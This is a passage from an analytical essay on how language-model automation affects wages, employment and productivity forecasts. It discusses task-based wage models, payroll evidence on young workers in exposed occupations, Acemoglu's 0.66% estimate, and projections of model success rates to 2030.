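Freund and Mann examine differences between workers with the same job. In their model, when a machine takes over a task, the worker's time moves to the other tasks in proportion to how much time they already took. In one example, a task that fills 20% of the week is automated, and the others grow from 40%, 30% and 10% of the week to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

The effect on a worker's pay depends on whether that worker was better at the lost task or at the rest:

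change in log wage = 0.20 × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the lost task)

A worker whose skill in the lost task is 0.5 higher loses about 10% of their pay, and a worker with the opposite profile gains about 10%. Two paralegals at the same firm could therefore fare quite differently if one is the firm's best researcher and the other is best with clients. These figures leave out effects on the whole occupation, such as higher productivity and lower prices.

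In the version of their paper presented in June, Freund and Mann (2026) project that if language models automated the tasks exposed to them, moderate exposure would raise workers' wages on average and high exposure would lower them. Social skills would become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, which would help low earners slightly more than high earners. The skill estimates come from a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979, so younger workers may have a different mix of skills.

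The results also differ between versions. In the 2025 draft, people who moved into highly exposed occupations gained the most, while in the 2026 version the largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in those occupations. The direction of the average effect therefore seems more reliable than the findings about who gains most.

### Consumer demand and the number of tasks

Suppose a model saves paralegals a fifth of their hours, so that each can handle 25% more cases. Whether firms then employ fewer of them depends on how many more cases clients bring when prices fall. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in quantity for each 1% fall in price. If the price of paralegal work falls in line with the hours it takes, employment changes roughly as follows:

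| Elasticity of demand | Change in paralegal jobs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% |
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | +12% |

The Substack writer aleximas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms also have more reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks. A firm that automates one of a job's twenty tasks still has to pay a worker for the other nineteen, but it saves the whole wage if the job has only one task. The essay's example is long-haul trucking, which scores low on most measures of exposure to language models but consists mainly of driving.

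According to Freund and Mann, only 2% of occupations have a single task that takes more than half of the worker's time. But some of these occupations are large, such as truck driving, which employs about 3 million Americans.

The essay also explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, so one bad task spoils everything. A worker divides their time equally among the tasks, and quality rises with time. Take a job with five tasks, each done at quality 1. If a machine does one of them at quality θ, the worker has 25% more time for each of the other four, and output becomes:

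θ × 1.25⁴ = 2.44 × θ

Output rises as long as θ is above 0.41, so even a machine much worse than the worker can help. This result assumes that quality grows in proportion to time without limit, which is doubtful. If a paralegal's time for each letter kept increasing by 25%, the letters would soon stop getting 25% better. But partial automation can make the remaining work more valuable even under a weaker assumption.

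A commenter on the essay concludes that if firms gain little from automating a job's early tasks and a lot from automating the last one, workers could become steadily more valuable until the job suddenly disappears.

Radiology is the usual example of a job that has survived automation of its best-known task, reading scans. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls Geoffrey Hinton's advice ten years ago to stop training radiologists. More than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, they check patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports. Some of the demand for radiologists comes from an aging population, so the shortage doesn't show that AI created radiology jobs.

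### OpenAI's four paths

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report from April, sorts 921 US occupations into four groups based on whether AI can do much of the work (exposure), whether the job still needs a person (bundling), and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to absorb the productivity gain.

Jobs at higher automation risk have high exposure to AI, little need for a person, and too little extra demand to support employment. Jobs that will reorganize still need people, but perhaps fewer of them. Jobs that grow with AI have enough extra demand to support employment. The remaining jobs face no clear pressure yet.

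| Group | Share of US jobs | Working time exposed to AI | Working time exposed and matched by ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67% | 15% | +0.3 points |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72% | 23% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% | +0.6 points |

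Richmond presents ChatGPT use as support for the framework. Use is much higher in the jobs at risk than in those with less immediate change, but it is almost as high in the jobs predicted to grow. The usage data therefore mainly confirm that people use AI more in exposed jobs. They can't show whether the framework separates growing jobs from threatened ones.

Unemployment doesn't separate the groups either, and it rose most in the one that faces the least pressure. However, Richmond assigns unemployed people to a group by their last job, which leaves out graduates who have never had one, so these figures would not show a fall in entry-level hiring.

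The answers to two of the three questions come from OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4 judged whether each occupation needs a person and estimated how much demand would rise if prices fell by 10%. Its estimates for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, but the published study Richmond cites for comparison found 0.72. An error of that size could easily move an occupation from one group to another.

OpenAI also sells the technology, so it has an interest in reporting that only 18% of jobs are at higher risk. It is fairly open about the report's limits, and says the groups show where change may come first but do not predict how many jobs will disappear. Richmond warns that the framework simplifies how tasks fit together and may overstate the risk of replacement. In a later report, OpenAI finds that a smaller share of jobs has high near-term automation potential in the EU than in the US.

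### Have exposed occupations lost jobs?

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

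Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among older workers.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. Separations fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one partial exception, a study by Hyman and colleagues (2026) with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

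The fall in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automation, collaboration and total use in the same comparison, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of automation. Collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This supports AI as an explanation, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously follow the split between automation and collaboration. But the measure is based on how conversations look, so it doesn't show whether the work was usable.

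Education is the biggest difficulty. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | ±10 |
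| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates removes about half of the gap, and chance could explain the rest. The job market may have become worse for all young graduates, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Or AI may mainly affect graduate work, in which case this comparison removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

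The timing of the decline is also disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates its start to before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving differently, especially during the pandemic. But they argue that the relative position of exposed jobs was back near its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. They also acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

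The pattern is similar in other countries. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations but stable employment overall. South Korea's central bank found a sharp fall in youth employment in exposed sectors, according to The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026).

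Because the results agree across countries, an error in ADP's sample is a less likely explanation. The countries could still share another cause, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. The French result for firms is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI, though firms that adopt AI may have already been growing faster, which would hide some losses.

### Has pay fallen?

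Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted employment but not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to measure exposure. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment.

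That wording is ambiguous, but the paper also estimates lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. This suggests that pay was roughly 6.7% lower than it otherwise would have been.

The two employment results may be compatible. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, so even a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 2%, which a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss. The pay results are harder to reconcile. Average pay in an occupation can fall because its mix of workers changes, but hiring fewer beginners should push the average up.

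Edlich and Slok also report a 24.3% decline in pay for service workers and no significant effect for top earners. AI alone is unlikely to have cut pay that much in jobs that mostly involve serving people, so something else probably affected those occupations at the same time. The payroll records, which track pay at the same firms each month, seem more reliable for now.

If AI were mainly removing the easier tasks from exposed jobs, Autor and Thompson's theory would predict fewer openings for beginners and higher pay for the workers who remain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer openings for beginners in the ADP data, but not the higher pay. Wages may take longer to adjust than hiring, or weaker demand for the work may be offsetting the increase.

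## What differences between occupations do to economic forecasts

Economists often forecast AI's effect on the economy by adding up the savings on individual tasks. Many apply one success rate to every occupation, although the MIT survey's rates run from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair. Using a single rate makes little difference to this standard calculation, but it matters much more in models where one kind of work can delay another.

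### From cheaper tasks to a more productive economy

Suppose a law firm spends $100 on producing its services, including $20 on summarizing records, and a language model makes the summaries 30% cheaper. The firm saves $6, or 6% of its costs, so it can produce about 6% more for the same money:

productivity gain ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving = 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Hulten's theorem justifies the same calculation for a whole economy. The result is the gain in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy turns labor, machines and other inputs into output. The explainer *AI Economics* (2026) describes two teams of forecasters who rely on the theorem.

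The theorem is exact only for very small savings. The law firm's true gain is 100/94 − 1, or 6.4%, and the theorem's error grows as savings increase. The theorem also assumes that a task's price reflects its value. The calculation counts only savings on existing work, so it leaves out gains from new products or faster research.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain over ten years:

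| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would find worth automating | 23% |
| Share of GDP affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labor in the affected tasks | 27% |
| Saving on all costs in the affected tasks | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

Acemoglu bases the exposed share of work on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. His 27% saving in labor costs is the average from two early experiments, one on office writing and one on customer support. Labor makes up only a little over half of costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The resulting productivity gain is less than 0.07% a year, or about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu considers even that too high, since the experiments covered fairly easy tasks, and lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

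In the second row, Acemoglu applies a single rate of 23% to every occupation, whether the work is a lawyer's drafting, a programmer's code or a nurse's notes. The rate comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, in which Svanberg and colleagues measured how much of that work would be cheap enough to automate.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation is presented as covering AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. That is a fair criticism of how people quote the 0.66%. As an estimate of savings on existing tasks, the figure is only as accurate as its inputs, which describe the tools of 2022 and 2023.

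### When a single rate gives the right answer

Replacing the single rate with separate rates for each occupation doesn't necessarily change the total. Suppose two occupations each account for half of the pay for exposed work, and firms could automate 13% of that work in one and 33% in the other. The average is still 23%, so the forecast stays the same. If the first occupation accounted for 80% of the pay, the average would be 17%, and the forecast would fall by about a quarter.

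So variation between occupations affects the forecast only if success is correlated with the wage bill. In the MIT survey it is. The table combines the survey's success rates with pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026):

| Job families | Share of workers | Share of pay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7% | 15% | 56.0% |
| Business and financial | 7% | 9% | 55.6% |
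| Computer and mathematical | 3% | 6% | 55.6% |
| Legal | 1% | 2% | 49.8% |
| Engineering, science and the arts | 4% | 5% | about 56% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 6% | 10% | 64.9% |
| Education | 6% | 6% | 61.0% |
| Construction | 4% | 4% | 68.4% |
| Community and social service | 2% | 2% | 61.5% |
| The other eleven families | 60% | 42% | about 65% |

The last row covers office, sales, service and manual work, where success rates range from 62.6% to 69.0%. Its average weights each occupational family by the employment shares in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. The pay data leave out the self-employed and most of farming.

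The seven families with the lowest success rates employ 22% of workers but earn 37% of the pay. Their average success rate is about 9.5 points below everyone else's. Weighting by pay instead of headcount therefore moves 15% of the weight across a gap of 9.5 points, which lowers the average by about 1.4 points. The full calculation gives nearly the same answer:

| Weights | Average success rate |
|---|---|
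| Number of ratings in the survey | 60.0% |
| Number of workers | 63.0% |
| Pay | 61.5% |
| Number of workers × share of tasks that passed the 10% screen | 61.5% |
| Pay × share of tasks that passed the 10% screen | 60.0% |

The last row is the closest match to Acemoglu's calculation, which applies the rate only to exposed work, though the row treats the eleven combined families as equally well paid. Its rate equals the survey's average because the survey already leans toward well-paid desk work. Multiplying exposed pay by the published 60% therefore gives almost the same result as accounting for occupations.

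Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. On the GDPval tasks, GLM 5.2 did well in management and poorly in office support, and repeating the rough calculation with its scores raises the average by about three points instead of lowering it. Each occupational family has only a few tasks, so these scores can't establish the direction, but they make it hard to argue that well-paid work is generally harder for models.

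Differences in exposure have a larger effect than differences in success. About 62% of tasks passed the screen when weighted by headcount, and about 68% when weighted by pay. Multiplying by the success rates gives 38% of tasks by headcount and 41% by pay. Models fail a little more often at well-paid workers' tasks, but much more of those workers' work is text. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) also finds that the workers most exposed, as measured by actual use of Claude, tend to be better paid.

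### Which input matters most

To compare the effects on Acemoglu's forecast, the table changes one assumption at a time, except that the fourth row builds on the third:

| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| The 23% varies between job families in proportion to the MIT success rates | 0.64% |
| Firms automate 60% of exposed work, the survey's success rate | 1.7% |
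| The 60% rises to 77% after two more years of progress | 2.2% |
| The cost saving per task is twice as large | 1.3% |

In the second row, 23% is the average across workers, and weighting by pay lowers it slightly. The third row is a high estimate, because firms won't automate every task a model can do. Mertens and colleagues warn that their success rates don't account for whether adoption is worth the cost, and that setting up a system can be expensive, especially for small firms.

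The fourth row uses the survey's estimate that leading models gain 0.411 in log-odds a year. At that rate, a 60% success rate rises to 77% in two years, a gain of 17 points. Weighting by pay changes the rate by only 1.5 points, which is less than models gain in two months. For forecasting total savings, knowing when the success rates were measured is therefore far more useful than knowing which occupations they came from.

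### Projecting success to 2030

Mertens and colleagues estimate progress among leading models with a single equation:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log10(task length in minutes) + 0.411 × years since January 2023

For a 90-minute task, log10(90) is 1.95, so the first two terms come to −0.16. A model released in mid-2024, a year and a half after the starting date, has log-odds of −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.45, or about 61% success. The same equation gives these rates for other dates and lengths:

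| Task length | Mid-2024 | December 2026 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 86% | 96% |
| 90 minutes | 61% | 81% | 94% |
| 10 hours | 55% | 77% | 92% |
| 120 hours | 47% | 70% | 89% |

These lengths cover almost the whole range in the survey, and the last column closely matches the published projection of 88% to 97% by 2030. The projections for stricter standards are 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success at the average-worker standard by about 2035, though with much less confidence.

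These rates apply only to text tasks that passed the screen, so 94% success doesn't mean that models could do 94% of anyone's job.

Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty. The yearly gain has a standard error of only 0.02, but the trend comes from little more than a year of releases, and the projection runs more than four years past the newest model in the survey. The 90-minute task would reach about 86% in January 2030 if the rate of progress had halved after August 2025, and about 99% if it had doubled.

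Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound because spending on computing power can't keep growing at its past rate and improvements in algorithms may be slowing. Results since then make that doubtful. The best score on the GDPval tasks rose from 48% to 85% in less than a year, a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds, which is more than four times the survey's yearly gain. The two tests use different standards, and some early GDPval failures were easily fixed formatting problems, but a faster pace than the survey's still seems plausible.

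Random errors by the graders limit how high the measured rate can go, so a repeat of the survey in 2030 could produce a rate below the projection even if the models perform as well as projected.

If every job family gains the same amount in log-odds, differences between occupations will shrink. A gain that raises the survey average from 60% to about 94% would raise legal work from 50% to 91% and installation and repair from 69% to 96%, narrowing the gap between them from 19 points to 5. But legal outputs would still fail about twice as often as installation and repair outputs, which would matter to an employer deciding whether to stop checking legal work.

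### A doubling time of 2.7 months

The survey's 2.7-month doubling time for task length follows from the same equation. When a task becomes twice as long, the log-odds of success fall by the slope times log10(2), which is 0.301. The doubling time is how long progress takes to make up that loss:

doubling time = 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months

The slope is in the numerator, so a flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time even if models improve no faster. These curves all have the same yearly gain of 0.411:

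| Slope | Doubling time | A task with 50% success, one year later |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 (single models in software tests) | 18 months | 60% |
| −0.308 (leading models in the MIT survey) | 2.7 months | 60% |
| −0.03 (almost flat) | 8 days | 60% |

Task length hardly affects success here, so a doubling time of eight days means that success rises by only ten points a year.

In the survey, whether progress is faster on superior work than on minimally acceptable work depends on the measure. When Mertens and colleagues count only outputs better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls to 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimal standard.

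Time horizons from the equation are no more informative, because they depend heavily on the success rate chosen. For December 2026, the equation puts the same models' horizon at about 20 seconds for 90% success, about 2.4 hours for 80%, and about 77,000 hours, or 39 years of full-time work, for 50%. The last figure is far longer than any task in the data.

### Extending software horizons to all work

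Forecasts that extend software horizons to other work carry over the steep fall in success with task length as well as the speed of progress. The table compares the two curves. For software, it assumes a current horizon of one 40-hour week, doubling every 3.6 months, and a slope of −2.0:

| Task length | Software, December 2026 | Software, December 2028 | MIT survey, December 2026 | MIT survey, December 2028 |
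|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 95% | over 99% | 81% | 91% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 98% | 73% | 86% |
| 400 hours | 12% | 88% | 67% | 82% |

Over two years, models on the software curve go from almost always failing at a ten-week (400-hour) project to completing it fairly reliably. On the survey's curve, their success rate starts higher and rises by 15 points. Both curves are extrapolated at that length, and the survey probably overstates success on long work because its answers are short.

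The software curve also gives higher success rates on short tasks, which make up most of an ordinary job. A forecaster who applied it to every occupation would conclude that models already do nearly all text work of an hour or two without errors. Workers in the survey rejected far too many answers on short tasks for that to be true, even allowing for improvements in newer models.

METR, which measures the software horizons, advises against using them this way. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, partly because most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that a program can't score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks.

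Mertens and colleagues contrast their results with the faster progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025). In that scenario, AI first automates programming, the automated programmers speed up AI research, and the resulting systems then overtake people at other work. The scenario therefore doesn't require software horizons to apply directly to other occupations. The survey can't test this sequence of events because its trend covers a period when people still did most of the research. If AI research speeds up, the gain of 0.411 a year will be the first figure to become inaccurate.

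### When the slowest work holds back the rest

Under Hulten's theorem, each saving counts separately, but real tasks often depend on each other. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast and still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

In the simplest model of this kind, each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. If machines take over a share s of the work at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, output per worker rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% by a hundred. Improving the machines at tasks they already do can't raise output beyond that limit, so further growth has to come from the hardest tasks.

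The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a growth model around such "weak links". In the model, machines improve quickly and take over more tasks, but the tasks left to people limit total output. Growth therefore speeds up slowly, and output in 2040 is only about 4% higher than it would be without the acceleration. This result depends on how poorly tasks substitute for one another and how slowly machines take over the last ones. If AI learned the remaining tasks within a few years, the same kind of model would produce very fast growth.

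A forecast that applies one average automatable share to all occupations can overstate growth if workers can't switch jobs. Take the paralegal and the home health aide from the earlier calculation, with automatable shares of 27% and 6%, and suppose each unit of output requires an hour of work from each. If people can switch between the jobs, output rises by 20%, based on the average share of 16.5%. If they can't, output rises by only 6%, because the aides' work limits it and the paralegals' spare time goes unused. A forecast that used the average share for both jobs would give 20% whether or not people could switch.

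Demand for an occupation also depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which replaced most of what operators did and sharply reduced demand for them, with a tool that only handles an economist's expense reports, which frees time for other tasks and may even increase demand for economists. Using data from 2010 to 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* reports that demand for an occupation falls with the average exposure of its tasks and, for a given average, rises with how unevenly that exposure is spread. A job in which AI does half of every task should therefore fare worse than one in which it does half of the tasks entirely and none of the others.

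Bottlenecks can also raise the value of the people who remain, as in the model by Gans and Goldfarb. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this idea to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents could spend the time on strategy, and better, cheaper service might attract more clients.

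If each lawyer can serve ten times as many clients, the profession will keep its size only if demand for legal work grows tenfold or lawyers spend much more time on each client. Gans accepts that the profession could shrink. The optimistic case depends on extra attention continuing to improve the result and on clients being willing to pay for it.

Gans adds that firms may change which tasks make up a job instead of leaving the remaining tasks with the same person. When AI reads scans, a hospital could have its radiologists both consult with doctors and supervise the model, or hire a specialist to supervise it. Forecasts that treat occupations as fixed leave this out. According to Gans, they may underestimate the reward for being especially good at one thing if jobs split, and overestimate it if jobs become broader.

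### Estimates from everyday use

Anthropic has estimated productivity gains from what people already do with Claude, rather than from what AI could do. It compares how long tasks take with and without Claude, then adds up the time savings across occupations, weighted by pay, much as Acemoglu does. Its first estimate was that these savings would add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth over ten years.

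That estimate of 1.8 points a year treated every conversation as a success. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic corrected for failed tasks, and the gain fell to about 1.2 points a year using success rates from chats and 1.0 using those from the programming interface. The correction is roughly proportional to the success rate, since about two-thirds of the chat tasks succeeded and two-thirds of 1.8 is 1.2.

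A proportional correction still slightly overstates the saving because, as in the GDPval time calculation, a failed attempt also takes time. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with Claude, including checking, and the result is usable 67% of the time. The average time is 12 + 0.33 × 60, or about 32 minutes, a saving of 47%. The proportional correction, which multiplies the original 80% saving by the success rate, gives 54%.

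Even Anthropic's corrected figure adds up to at least 10% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. The gap is partly because Anthropic's figure measures labor productivity and Acemoglu's measures total factor productivity. The main reasons, though, are that Anthropic assumes larger savings per task and assumes the whole workforce will adopt current uses of Claude within the decade, while Acemoglu assumes firms will automate less than 5% of the economy's work. The forecasts depend much more on how many people use the model, and for what, than on how often it fails.

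The estimate of 1.0 to 1.2 points depends on adoption spreading to people who don't use AI yet. Claude probably helps more than average with the tasks people bring to it, so extending the savings to everyone else's work may be too optimistic. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that models stay at their 2025 level, which a forecast for the 2030s should not do.

### Forecasts for single occupations

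A forecast for a single occupation, such as paralegals, must account for differences between occupations that a forecast of total output can average over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the most widely used forecasts by occupation. Anthropic finds that the Bureau projects less growth through 2034 in occupations where Claude already does more of the work, so the two sources agree on the broad direction. But they aren't fully independent, since both partly reflect common beliefs about AI. The Bureau also assumes that technology will change jobs at about the historical pace. If the MIT projection is even roughly right, that assumption matters more than the differences between occupations.

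Freund and Mann's June 2026 wage projection also starts from occupational tasks. It depends less on how good the models are than on how well workers do the tasks that aren't automated, which the MIT survey didn't measure.

Past forecasts by occupation give little reason for confidence. Anthropic cites an influential attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing. Liu and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that automation could eliminate 400 million to 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, raise the opposite worry, that older automation forecasts covered too few occupations. Forecasters can make both kinds of error at once, since they can be right that a machine could do a task and still be wrong about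 what happens to the people who do it now.
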